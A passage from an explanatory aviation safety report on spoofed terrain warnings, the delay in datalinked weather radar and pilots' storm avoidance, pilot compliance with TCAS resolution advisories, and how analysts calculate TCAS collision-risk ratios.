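The current version of the bulletin, EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), repeats the warning about steep climbs. It recommends that airlines train crews to recognise interference and assess its effect on terrain warnings. It advises crews who suspect spoofing to check their position against sources that don't use satellites, compare satellite time with other clocks, listen closely to the radio and follow the aircraft manufacturer's instructions. These recommendations are not mandatory, and EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition requiring a formal directive.

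The US FAA's slide deck *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (2024) has a page on false alerts and warnings. In it, the FAA strongly urges people to report interference and explains that it publishes notices to pilots once it has corroborated a report. Such a notice gives crews some reason, even before a terrain warning sounds in the area, to doubt it.

OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) suggests switching off the look-ahead function at cruise altitude, provided that the procedure is approved for the aircraft. The Superjet's captain did something similar, but it is far safer at cruise altitude because no mountain reaches 35,000 feet and a pressure altimeter can confirm the height without satellites. A crew at 6,000 feet in cloud can't be as sure of clearing the terrain, particularly if spoofing has also left them unsure where they are.

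### Whether false warnings weaken belief in true ones

In July 2024, OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024) stated that crews were "starting to get used to ignoring" terrain warnings that they had once always followed. The workgroup's final report also described an increasing acceptance of risk. The workgroup had 950 participants, according to OPSGROUP (2024), so it drew on wide experience, but the people most troubled by spoofing may well have been the most likely to volunteer. Their testimony is good evidence that some pilots have become used to false warnings, but it doesn't establish how many would ignore a real one.

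Laboratory findings that false alarms reduce compliance make the concern plausible. The steep climbs that EASA reported are evidence against it, at least for some crews. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal quoted aviation safety officials who thought spoofing had disrupted flights without posing major safety risks. Settling the question would require comparing the same pilots' responses to genuine warnings before and after repeated exposure to false ones, and none of this evidence includes that comparison.

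A pilot would have some reason to become more sceptical. Suppose that 1 terrain warning in 50 is genuine and interference multiplies the false ones by 10. The genuine share falls from 2% to about 0.2%. That is still above the 0.1% threshold used earlier, so a pilot with no other information should still climb. But pilots usually have other information. At cruise altitude the chance of hitting a mountain is practically zero, while in cloud below the minimum safe altitude it may be much higher than average. The danger is that pilots who get used to dismissing warnings at cruise altitude will also dismiss them in cloud below the minimum safe altitude.

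Interference earlier in a flight could also leave a crew with no warning as they descend towards high ground. OPSGROUP found that the terrain warning system may not work properly after spoofing, even once the true satellite signal has returned. A crew that switched off the look-ahead function in cruise may forget to restore it, and even if they remember, the system may still be using a false position.

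## Storm avoidance with datalinked radar, onboard radar and the view outside

Most weather displays show where rain is falling and leave the choice of route to the pilot, who may also have the aircraft's own radar, the view outside and a controller's advice. US guidance recommends staying at least 20 nautical miles from a severe thunderstorm, because turbulence and hail can reach well beyond the visible rain. To keep that distance, a pilot has to know where the storm is now, and the available pictures of it differ in age and coverage.

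### Three pictures of the same storm

Datalinked radar images come from radars on the ground, which in the United States belong to the NEXRAD network. Each radar sweeps the sky at a series of angles and measures how strongly rain reflects its signal. A service provider combines data from many sites into one coloured map, called a mosaic, and transmits it to aircraft from ground stations or satellites. The pilot can see a line of storms hundreds of miles away and plan a route around it early.

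*The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing* (Beringer and Ball, 2004) describes gaps in the mosaic. The lowest beam points half a degree above the horizon and the Earth curves away beneath it, so at 124 nautical miles from the radar the beam is 14,700 feet up, and rain below that height doesn't appear. Mountains block some beams in the western United States, and no beam points steeply enough to detect rain directly above the radar. The map is also made of square blocks. In 2016, AOPA, a US pilots' association, gave the block size of the free national mosaic as 10 kilometres, which is large enough to hide a gap between storms or the edge of a storm.

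The aircraft's own radar gives a nearly live picture, but it covers only the sky ahead, and heavy rain limits its range. The pilot also has to aim the radar dish, and a beam aimed too high passes over the wettest part of a storm, which makes the storm look weak. Many light aircraft carry no radar, so their pilots' only radar picture is the datalinked mosaic.

By looking outside, pilots can see clouds that contain too little rain for radar to detect. This does not help when the aircraft is in cloud, and at night a pilot may see a storm only when lightning illuminates it.

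### Why a one-minute-old image can contain old data

The age on the cockpit display counts only from when the provider created the mosaic, but the radar data in it are already older. The radar takes minutes to complete its sweeps, the data take time to reach the provider, and the provider builds a new mosaic only at intervals. Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that a new mosaic doesn't necessarily include new data from every radar.

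Suppose one radar finishes scanning a storm at 12:00, the provider builds a mosaic at 12:10 from the latest data it has, and the pilot looks at it at 12:11. The display shows an age of one minute, but the storm is drawn where it was 11 minutes ago. If a neighbouring radar sent new data at 12:08, its part of the picture is three minutes old.

In extreme cases, datalinked radar data can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the display indicates, according to a safety alert from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB 2012, revised 2015). If the display shows an age of one minute but the data are 21 minutes old, a storm moving at 40 knots has travelled 14 nautical miles since the data were collected. A pilot who corrects for the displayed age will shift the storm's position by only 0.7 miles. If he plans to pass 20 miles in front of the storm, he will pass less than 7 miles in front of it.

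Many displays show the aircraft's current position on the same map. This makes the error harder to notice, because the aircraft symbol moves continuously while the storm image stays where the radar last detected the storm.

### The accidents behind the safety alert

The NTSB issued its alert after investigating two fatal accidents in which pilots had radar mosaics available near fast-changing storms. In one, a Eurocopter AS350 helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, on 25 March 2010; the other involved a Piper light aircraft. According to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*, the display in both aircraft gave the image's age as one minute when the data were as much as five to eight minutes old. CNN's *NTSB* (2012) put the helicopter's data at about five minutes old and the Piper's at six or more.

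The board thought the pilots might have misread the displayed age, but nobody can know what they believed. The delays were also modest. In five to eight minutes, a storm moving at 40 knots travels about 3 to 5 nautical miles, which would matter only to a pilot planning to pass much closer than 20 miles. Even with a 20-minute delay, a storm would have to move at 60 knots to cover 20 miles, although it can also grow in that time. The greater danger is that the radar picture encourages pilots to fly close to storms, where a small error in position matters.

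An Aviation Week writer later found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database whose analysis mentioned NEXRAD, eight of them classified as loss of control in flight. The count can't show whether the displays have caused or prevented deaths, because flights in which pilots used them to avoid storms don't appear in the database.

### A gap between two storms

*Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation* (Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues, 2001) compared 13 instrument-rated pilots who had a datalinked weather display with 12 who didn't. All 25 flew a simulator with no view outside until just before landing, and all could ask for weather information by radio. Their task was to carry insulin from Newport News, Virginia, to a patient at Wallops Island, stopping at Richmond for another drug. The experimenters replayed weather recorded in April 2000, and the radar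 mosaic on the display was 7 to 14 minutes old.

The first decision came at Richmond, where a storm was approaching the airport at about 40 knots. The experimenters counted a decision as good if the pilot turned away early enough to stay five miles from the hazard. Six of the 12 pilots without the display did so, as did six or seven of the 13 with it (the report gives both figures). The storm moved almost five miles in seven minutes.

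On the way to Wallops Island, two storm cells lay across the route, 10 to 12 miles apart. The experimenters had enlarged the cells slightly to make the gap between them tempting. A good decision was to go around to the south and stay at least 10 miles away. Eleven of the 12 pilots without the display did this, but only five of the 12 with it. If the display had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 3% by an exact test.

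The main reason seems to be where the pilots looked for help. All but one of the pilots without the display relied on the controller to guide them around the storms. Eight of the 12 with the display used it as their main source, although the controller's picture was more recent. Both pictures came from the same radar recordings, so agreement between them would have added little evidence.

The pilots also misread the display. It didn't show the aircraft's position, and half of the pilots thought the storm was two to four times as far away as it was. The experimenters had told them twice that the images would be 7 to 14 minutes old. Most remembered this at the start of the flight but soon treated the images as live. To work out an image's age, they had to compare its time stamp with the cockpit clock, and many were too busy flying in cloud to keep doing it.

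These results don't measure the display's overall value. *The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making* (Novacek, Burgess and colleagues, 2001), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that both experiments were designed specifically to identify hazards. A flight with a tempting gap and an urgent delivery will produce more bad decisions than an ordinary one. The experiment does show that a pilot can make a worse choice with more information, if the pilot relies on the new source instead of a better one.

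A NASA flight test near real storms also found that pilots were drawn to using datalinked radar at close range. In *Tactical vs. Strategic Behavior*, Latorella and Chamberlain (2002) had a test pilot fly teams of three pilots towards storms, starting about 120 nautical miles away and turning back at about 20. All three pilots had radio reports. One also had the view outside, and another had a datalinked display. The 12 pilots in the main analysis each tried all three conditions. They answered questions about the weather but didn't fly the aircraft, so the test couldn't measure how close they would have gone.

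Official guidance recommended using datalinked weather to plan a route well in advance, not to steer between storm cells. But these pilots wanted features including sharper images for precise course changes and an indication of whether they could fly through a storm. Latorella and Chamberlain concluded that pilots would use the display for close manoeuvring despite the guidance. However, the experimenters hadn't told the pilots about the restriction, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion.

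### With the storm visible outside

Beringer and Ball tested what happens when the pilot can see the storm. Thirty-two pilots from general aviation, which is most civil flying outside the airlines, flew a simulator from Santa Rosa, New Mexico, towards Albuquerque as heavy rain moved into the area. Eight had no radar image. The others had a radar mosaic of blocks 2, 4 or 8 kilometres wide, on a map that showed their own position. The data were 6 minutes old on arrival and updated every 6 minutes.

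| Image | Diverted to another airport | Came within 20 nautical miles of the storm | Came within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km blocks | 7 of 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 km blocks | 7 of 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 km blocks | 8 of 8 | 3 | 0 |
| None | 5 of 8 | 5 | 3 |

The average closest approach didn't differ significantly between the groups. Unlike in the Virginia experiment, pilots without an image were, if anything, the most likely to continue, with three of eight flying on to Albuquerque compared with two of the 24 who had one. These numbers are too small to rule out chance. But together the two experiments suggest that the effect of a weather display depends on what the pilot would otherwise use, which was a controller with fresher radar in Virginia and mainly the pilot's own eyes in New Mexico.

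Coarse images may have kept pilots away from the storm partly because the software gave each large block the colour of the heaviest rain anywhere inside it. A single small red square could turn an 8-kilometre block red, which made the storm look bigger and hid some of the gaps. Pilots with the sharpest image took longer to decide than those with 4-kilometre blocks, and more of them tried to get through to Albuquerque. Sharper data show the rain more accurately, but they can also make a gap look safer than it is when the storm is moving.

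Pilots often relied on the view outside over the image. Eight of the 24 pilots with an image used it to steer close to the storm, and seven of those eight switched to looking outside once they were in or under the cloud. Several pilots said they would continue as long as they could see some ground and felt no turbulence. The simulated storm gave them fewer warning signs than a real one would.

The view outside may not be an independent check on the display, either. In *Influence of Graphical METARS on Pilots' Weather Judgment*, 24 general aviation pilots estimated visibility and cloud height in simulated weather, some with a display of airport weather reports and some without. The display influenced their estimates. A pilot who looks outside to check a reassuring report may therefore judge the weather to be better than it is.

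These displays all date from around 2000, and newer ones are easier to read in some respects. But *Interpretability of Aviation Weather Information Displays for General Aviation* (Blickensderfer, Guinn and colleagues, 2020) found that general aviation pilots misinterpreted information from most of the weather products tested.

### When the two radar pictures disagree

Airline crews usually have onboard radar, so a datalinked mosaic of ground radar gives them a second picture, which may contradict the first. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005) studied how crews handle such conflicts in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*. Twelve two-pilot crews flew a desktop simulator from New York to Miami and back, meeting six possible storms. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each one, they saw an onboard radar image and a ground mosaic and decided whether to deviate.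 Sometimes both images showed a storm, and sometimes only one did.

Crews gave more weight to their onboard radar than to the datalinked mosaic. Their average confidence that a storm existed was 92 out of 100 when both showed it, but 68 when only the mosaic did. When the onboard radar showed the storm, crews became more confident that they should deviate as they got closer. When only the mosaic showed it, their confidence barely changed.

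That is a sensible way to treat a live picture and a delayed one. If the onboard radar shows clear air 20 miles ahead, that is good evidence that an older datalinked mosaic showing a storm there is out of date, provided that no nearer storm is blocking the beam. At 160 miles the case for relying on the onboard radar is weaker, because it detects less of the storm and the crew has time to wait for another mosaic.

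Two airline captains had decided beforehand what the crews should do, ranking safety first, then passenger comfort and then cost. The crews agreed with them on 171 of 288 decisions, or 59%. Agreement was more likely when only the mosaic showed a storm, in which case crews tended to stay on course, and less likely when only the onboard radar did. Crews may therefore have been right to discount the mosaic but too quick to turn for a storm that only their own radar showed. The evidence for either conclusion is limited because the images were still pictures, no controller took part, and the crews could not leave the route, so a wrong choice at 160 miles could carry over to later decisions about the same storm.

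### Predicting where crews will deviate

Software that plans routes around storms may find a short path clear of heavy rain, but the path is useless if the crew refuses to fly it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's convective weather avoidance model, which Rich DeLaura and James Evans introduced in 2006, estimates where crews will refuse to fly.

The researchers compared the planned routes of airliners with the tracks the aircraft flew, and matched both to radar data from the same time. Where a planned route crossed a storm, they recorded whether the aircraft went around it or continued. The storm feature that best separated the two groups was the height of the storm's top relative to the aircraft, followed by the intensity of the rain. Crews well above a storm usually continued, even over heavy rain.

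The model uses this pattern to map, for each altitude, the probability that a pilot would deviate at each point. It can also produce these maps for a later time by using forecasts of rain and storm height instead of measurements. The maps may show a storm blocking a route at 31,000 feet but not at 39,000, a difference that an ordinary rain map would not show.

Planners need the probabilities because the software can close too much airspace or too little. If it treats all heavy rain as closed airspace, it sends aircraft on long detours that their crews would not have requested. If it treats too little as closed, crews ask to turn at the last minute and the controller has to find room for them. Suppose 12 flights are due to use a route in the next hour and each has a 25% chance of deviating. The controller should expect three deviations, and if the crews decided independently, the chance that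 all 12 would stay on the route would be only about 3%. In practice crews hear and follow one another, so an hour with no deviations, or with a sudden rush of them, is more likely than that calculation implies. NASA's Dynamic Weather Routes software, which American Airlines began testing in 2012, used the model to look for shorter routes that crews would probably accept.

The predicted probability of deviation doesn't measure how dangerous a route is, because the model learns what crews did, including their mistakes and any turns that controllers requested. Behaviour also changes with the phase of flight. In 1999, Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of Lincoln Laboratory found that crews arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth were more willing to enter storms when near the airport, running late, flying after dark or following another aircraft. A model fitted to cruising flights would overestimate how often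 such crews turn away. It could also become outdated if new cockpit displays change where pilots are willing to fly.

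## TCAS in airline service, and why pilots do not always follow it

Crews are expected to follow a TCAS resolution advisory, whereas they choose their own way around a storm. Estimates of how often crews do not follow an advisory in service range from 1% to more than 60%. Much of this variation arises because the studies counted different responses as following an advisory.

### What each study counted

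Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, quote an earlier analysis of US radar data in which pilots followed 41% of climb commands and 59% of descend commands. Londner and Moss define compliance as reaching at least 400 feet per minute in the commanded direction within 15 seconds, citing the earlier analysis as a precedent. This test is lenient because TCAS is designed for a response of 1,500 feet per minute after about 8 seconds. An aircraft already climbing at 500 feet per minute would pass even if the pilot ignored a command to climb. The US monitoring radars sweep only about once every 4.6 seconds, too seldom to time a response accurately, and nearly all of them cover the airspace around large airports.

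Londner and Moss also cite a European study, likewise from before 2017, that reported 59% compliance with climb and descend commands combined. They don't give the study's definition of compliance, so the figure can't be used to compare European crews with American ones.

EUROCONTROL's radar study covered twelve months and more than nine million flight hours in the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) reported in *What's going on up there?* that pilots followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction on 34%. An advisory counted as followed if the aircraft was close to the required vertical speed 8 seconds later. For a climb command, that meant between 1,200 and 2,200 feet per minute, according to Drozdowski's (2020) slides, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*.

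Some pilots would fail this test even if they responded exactly as TCAS assumes. About two thirds of the advisories were commands to level off, often given to aircraft climbing or descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute. In 8 seconds, the standard response changes the vertical speed by only about 1,450 feet per minute. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute would still be climbing at about 650, and that could count as an opposite response in the study.

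*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a second test, Method B, after comments from other specialists. It allows for the pilot's reaction time, the aircraft's limited acceleration and errors in the radar data. By this test, pilots followed 55% of advisories, responded too weakly to 31% and excessively to 4%, didn't respond to 9%, and went the wrong way in 1%.

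The original test, now called Method A, classed 315 of the 759 responses to level-off commands as opposite, while Method B classed only one that way. The 2020 article had said that the pilots in those 315 cases increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it, but nearly all of them were reducing it or not changing it measurably.

Even by Method B, pilots followed only 30% of climb commands and 34% of descend commands, compared with 63% of level-offs. Allowing 12 seconds instead of 8 didn't improve the figures for climbs and descents, so timing doesn't explain the poor results. Crews in level flight did worst, following 2 of 38 climb or descend commands and making no measurable response to 24.

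Michalski and Drozdowski also recorded 29 commands, each lasting at least 8 seconds, that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. By Method A, pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to 18 of them. The sample is small, but the reversal logic added after Überlingen can help only if crews follow the reversals they receive.

### What pilots reported

EUROCONTROL and IATA also surveyed pilots in an anonymous online questionnaire that drew 3,800 responses. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 report, 194 of the 1,321 pilots (15%) who answered the question about unfollowed advisories recalled at least one in the past five years that they couldn't follow or hadn't followed precisely. Many pilots had received more than one advisory, so the share of advisories not followed was lower, an estimated 11%. A EUROCONTROL infographic mistakenly gives the 15% as a share of advisories. It also lists 6% opposite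 responses without explaining how they were counted.

The survey could only capture cases where pilots noticed that they hadn't followed an advisory, remembered it and chose to report it. A pilot who levelled off four seconds late would probably remember following the command. Of the 194 pilots who reported not following at least one advisory, 55 didn't answer when asked how many they had not followed.

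| Evidence | What counted as following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| US radar, quoted by Londner and Moss | 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 41% of climbs, 59% of descents |
| European radar, quoted by Londner and Moss | Definition not quoted | 59% of climbs and descents |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method A | Close to the required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% overall, 22% of climbs, 25% of descents |
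| Michalski and Drozdowski, Method B | As much change as could be expected in 8 seconds | 55% overall, 30% of climbs, 34% of descents |
| EUROCONTROL survey | The pilot's own recollection | About 89% overall |

The results of the survey and Method B are closer than the table suggests. By Method B, pilots didn't respond or went the wrong way in 10% of cases, close to the 11% that pilots reported in the survey. In 2011 data cited by EUROCONTROL, pilots in en-route airspace did not react to 11% of advisories, reacted in the opposite direction to 3%, and flew at the wrong vertical speed in another 21%. The large differences between studies come mainly from responses in the right direction that were late or weak. The lowest estimates, 4% worldwide and 1% in Europe, came from IATA keyword searches of databases, which would miss any case described in other words.

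Radar studies cannot count advisories that TCAS did not give. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an online summary last revised in March 2025, reports that an average of 122 flights a day in the same European airspace operated with TCAS out of service. Others flew with it set to give traffic advisories only. The summary still relies on the radar study first published in 2020, and it suggests that deciding which of the two methods is better may require data recorded on aircraft.

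### Why pilots decline a command

Radar data show what an aircraft did but not why, so the evidence on pilots' reasons comes from the survey. About 130 pilots gave a reason for not following an advisory. Of these, 59 (45%) said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were close to the ground. Only 5% said they distrusted TCAS, and 4% said they had a contradictory instruction from a controller, the kind of conflict that led to the Überlingen collision.

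*TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results, classes about 38% of the cases in which pilots did not follow an advisory as possibly legitimate, including those where the advisory was too brief, the aircraft was near terrain or it was approaching closely spaced runways. The summary doesn't count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason, and pilots had done so in about 70% of the cases it treats as unjustified.

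These refusals were more common at low altitude. Of the 188 pilots who described an advisory below 3,000 feet, 64 (34%) had not followed it, compared with 26 of 368 (7%) above 20,000 feet. Both percentages are probably too high, because pilots who had failed to follow any advisory were told to describe that one. The difference is still large, and is consistent with pilots relying on their eyes when they are low and near an airport.

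Michalski and Drozdowski found no such pattern in the radar data and argued that this contradicted the usual belief about low altitudes. But only 27 of the 1,029 responses they assessed came from below 3,000 feet, so their study can't rule out a larger problem near airports. It is good evidence that poor compliance also occurs at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft.

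Pilots may also reject a command because of what they see on the traffic display. In one incident described by EUROCONTROL, a Boeing 777 was descending towards a climbing Cessna business jet. TCAS commanded the 777 to continue down through the Cessna's altitude. The captain thought descending towards an aircraft below him would make matters worse, so the crew levelled off. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and only 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. The display had shown the captain the Cessna's current position, but the right manoeuvre depended on where the Cessna would be when the two aircraft met.

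### When declining is harmless

A pilot who doesn't follow an advisory isn't necessarily in danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet vertically. In the United States, aircraft flying under visual rules normally cruise 500 feet above or below the altitudes used by instrument flights, so many pass each other with that separation. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) reports that some aviation organisations wanted fewer advisories that seemed unnecessary.

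These percentages cover all the advisories in the analysis, including those that pilots followed. They show that pilots could have safely declined many advisories, but not how often pilots judged correctly. A pilot also can't assume that the other aircraft will stay 500 feet away, since it may start to climb or descend.

In Europe, the common harmless case of not following TCAS involves a command to level off, given to an aircraft that is climbing or descending fast towards a cleared level 1,000 feet from another aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a widespread belief that pilots often wait until they reach their cleared level before they comply. In the climbing cases that passed within a nautical mile and 1,000 feet, aircraft whose responses Method A classed as "opposite" had a larger average vertical gap (872 feet) than those that complied (615 feet). Most of the "opposite" group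 had probably just levelled off late, at their cleared level.

Ignoring a climb or descend command looks more dangerous. By Method B, crews in similarly close encounters who followed the command passed with an average vertical gap of about 460 feet, compared with about 280 feet for those who did not respond. The comparison includes only 7 crews who followed the command and 26 who did not respond, and the encounters may have differed from the start, so the response may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason to treat no response to "Climb" as a different failure from a weak response to "Level off".

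### Whether seeing the other aircraft is enough

The FAA makes an exception for crews who are certain about the aircraft in sight. EUROCONTROL explains that ICAO's stricter rules make no allowance for seeing the traffic, in any class of airspace or any weather.

The first argument for the US approach is that many advisories involve aircraft that are already safely separated. On a clear day, a crew may have been watching the aircraft beside them for several minutes before TCAS sounds. They know which runway it is approaching and can see that it is holding its course, but TCAS doesn't take either into account. A sudden climb on final approach would force them to abandon the landing and could bring them closer to other traffic.

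The argument for the stricter rule is that pilots have very little time to confirm which aircraft triggered the advisory or where it is going. They can also identify the right aircraft but misjudge its height. In another incident that EUROCONTROL describes, a controller told the crew of an Avro RJ100 airliner about an ultralight ahead, and they reported it in sight. TCAS then commanded a climb. The pilot judged that the ultralight was already above him and descended instead, but it was 200 feet below. The aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet apart vertically.

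The crew of a British Aerospace 125 business jet made a different mistake by not noticing that a Cessna 152 they could see near the airport was descending. They continued their own descent despite a command to climb. The two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the first command would have separated them vertically by more than 250 feet. The Cessna's pilot didn't see the jet until the last moment, so the jet's crew couldn't count on him to keep clear.

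Both crews had the right aircraft in view, so requiring definite identification would not alone have prevented either mistake. The US exception also requires the crew to be sure of staying clear, and both crews seem to have believed they would. The exception is therefore easiest to defend when the crew has watched the other aircraft for some time and knows its intentions. It is much harder to defend for a small aircraft first noticed moments before the alert, or one whose pilot may turn or descend without warning.

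The stricter rule causes some unnecessary manoeuvres, but many advisories require little or no change of path. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020) also points out that a pilot who doesn't respond reduces the protection of every aircraft in the encounter. On balance, the argument for the stricter rule is stronger where traffic is unpredictable. But the survey suggests that pilots often rely on their eyes whatever the rule, and neither the survey nor the radar figures show how much a stricter rule changes their behaviour.

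### Training and monitoring

Pilots get little practice with TCAS in normal flying. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would expect about one every eight years. Most practice therefore has to happen in a simulator, where pilots often know what is coming.

According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots who were given advisories in training without warning tended to respond better to real ones. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends training with realistic scenarios and no advance warning. The finding is plausible because surprise is part of a real encounter, but it relies on pilots' own reports. Airlines that use surprise scenarios may also train their pilots better in other ways.

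The survey also found that training covered commands to cross the other aircraft's altitude, like the one the 777's captain rejected, only about 30% of the time. But only about 5% of the pilots involved in unfollowed advisories had received no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of training explains few of the cases.

If pilots decline to follow TCAS mainly because they can see the other aircraft, surprise alone in training may not be enough. In a simulator session flown in cloud, pilots learn to respond quickly, but they don't practice following the alert when their eyes suggest otherwise. A better exercise would show them an aircraft that looks safely clear but is about to descend, or a harmless aircraft near the one that triggered the alert.

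Airlines can check how pilots actually responded through flight-data monitoring, which analyses recordings downloaded from aircraft after they land. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend examining every advisory because there are so few. An analyst compares the response time and vertical speed with the airline's limits. If the crew needs to discuss the event, a safety manager can replay an animation of the flight with both pilots, preferably with a training captain present. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend keeping this discussion positive and aimed at learning.

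These recordings avoid the long gaps between radar sweeps, and the discussion can reveal what the crew saw. If the pilots haven't filed a report, the airline may have to contact them through an intermediary who protects their identity, which complicates the process. Airlines also rarely publish their results, as Drozdowski and Michalski note, so even if many companies have good information about compliance, there may be no figure for the whole industry.

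### Letting the autopilot respond

Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the advisory automatically. EUROCONTROL examined four safeguards in a 2017 study and rated only this one highly effective. It gave low ratings to improved training, enforcement of the rule, and an autopilot function that slows the climb or descent near the selected altitude to reduce the number of advisories. The ratings were expert judgements about how many kinds of failure each measure could address, not how many collisions it would prevent. EUROCONTROL still thought training could help with the common problem of visual acquisition.

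The 2011 *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, from Europe's air traffic research programme SESAR, tested what would happen if all aircraft with TCAS could respond automatically. Its simulations combined models of aircraft encounters, pilot responses and altimeter errors. The researchers varied the autopilot's delay and acceleration, assumed that either half or all of the aircraft carried TCAS, and compared full compliance with the compliance rate for manual flying.

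Automatic responses brought significant safety and operational benefits in all of these cases, provided the autopilot responded within 4 seconds. The benefits remained even when compliance was no better than in manual flying, so part of the gain must have come from flying the manoeuvre more promptly and accurately. For the airliner in the opening example, responding in 4 seconds would add only about 25 feet of vertical movement compared with the standard 5-second response, but about 150 feet compared with a 10-second response.

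SESAR also simulated issuing the advisory 3 seconds later and having the autopilot respond after 2 seconds. The autopilot's response delay is 3 seconds shorter than the delay in the present design, so there is still as much time for the manoeuvre. The later advisory gives the other aircraft more time to level off or turn away before TCAS sounds. In the simulations, this made the advisories more compatible with air traffic control and more acceptable by the study's measures. An automatic response could therefore reduce one of the reasons pilots distrust alerts, as well as the effect of that distrust.

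The validation was a simulation, so its results depend on how well the models represented real encounters and pilots. Use of the system was limited at first. In 2017, EUROCONTROL reported that only one manufacturer offered it, on new models and as an upgrade for some older aircraft, and that other manufacturers were unlikely to follow because of patents.

When the autopilot is engaged in this mode, it starts the manoeuvre while the crew is still looking for the other aircraft, and the crew has to intervene to stop it. That helps when the advisory is right, but the crew must still recognise the rare case when following it isn't safe. In one of EUROCONTROL's incidents, a regional jet that had broken off its landing received a command to descend near high ground. The crew could see the departing Airbus that had triggered the command, judged the terrain to be the greater danger, and turned away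 instead.

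## Calculating how far TCAS reduces collision risk

Compliance figures don't show how many collisions TCAS prevents, because a pilot can ignore a hundred harmless advisories without consequence and then ignore one that matters. Collisions are too rare to settle the question by counting, so analysts simulate very large numbers of encounters with and without TCAS. They count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At that distance only luck keeps them apart, and Raynaud and Arino (2006), in *Final report on the safety of ACAS II*, put the chance of an actual collision at about one in ten. (ACAS is the international name for systems such as TCAS.)

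The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In *ACAS safety studies*, Carpenter (2004) gives the example of an airspace that regularly has 10 collisions a year. If every aircraft were then fitted with TCAS, a risk ratio of 0.1 would mean one collision a year. Even if TCAS caused that collision, it would have reduced the total by nine.

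TCAS can cause a collision by moving aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. The risk ratio therefore has an unresolved part, from near-collisions that TCAS fails to prevent, and an induced part, from those it creates. Suppose 1,000 encounters would end in near-collisions without TCAS. If 150 of them still do with TCAS, and 50 new ones occur, the risk ratio is (150 + 50) / 1,000, or 0.20.

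A low ratio does not mean that an airspace is safe, because the ratio does not measure how many conflicts there were to begin with. Carpenter points out that a perfectly safe airspace would not need TCAS and might be better off without it.

### The logic alone and the whole system

Analysts calculate two kinds of risk ratio. The logic risk ratio measures how well the software that chooses the commands works, usually assuming that TCAS tracks every aircraft perfectly and pilots respond exactly as intended. The full-system risk ratio also accounts for the possibility that the other aircraft has no working transponder, that the pilot sees and avoids it, that the controller intervenes, or that the pilot ignores the command or responds weakly.

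*ACAS Safety Study* (Chabert and Arino, 2002) calculated both for European airspace. It modelled the 2002 reduction in vertical spacing from 2,000 to 1,000 feet at high altitude and the 2005 extension of compulsory TCAS to smaller airliners and business jets. In the logic calculation, 20% of pilots ignored their commands and the rest followed them perfectly. The risk ratio was 35.4%, and nearly three quarters of that came from encounters in which neither aircraft manoeuvred, because each either had no TCAS or had a pilot who ignored it.

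They used an event tree to calculate the full-system ratio. The tree starts with two aircraft that will pass close together horizontally, on paths that should trigger a TCAS command. It splits at each uncertain event, such as whether the aircraft are on a collision course and whether TCAS tracks the other aircraft. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that sequence, and adding the probabilities of the branches that end badly gives the total risk.

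### One branch of the tree

Chabert and Arino list the tree's probabilities but not how all the branches join, so the following multiplication is a simplified reconstruction. Suppose an aircraft with TCAS is on a collision course with one that has only an older transponder. The calculation covers the branch in which TCAS works, nobody can see anything, no controller is involved and the pilot ignores the command.

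| Event | Probability | Share of encounters still on this branch |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft reports its altitude | 0.92 | 92% |
| TCAS tracks it | 0.97 | 89% |
| Visibility is too poor for a sighting | 0.20 | 18% |
| No controller is already dealing with the conflict | 0.80 | 14% |
| The pilot doesn't follow the command | 0.18 | 2.6% |

In about 1 in 40 of these encounters, then, a working TCAS gives a command that the pilot ignores, with no other protection left.

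Clear weather changes the outcome a great deal, because a pilot who ignores TCAS then has about a 73% chance of avoiding the other aircraft by eye. This figure is the product of the probabilities that the other aircraft is within view from the cockpit windows (0.804), that the pilot looks for it (0.95), finds it with a working traffic display (0.98), judges it correctly (0.99) and acts on the sighting (0.99).

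The 98% chance of finding the other aircraft looks too high. The Boeing 727 crews in the 1989 simulator experiment saw only about 55% of the aircraft that triggered traffic advisories, although many of those aircraft may have stayed farther away.

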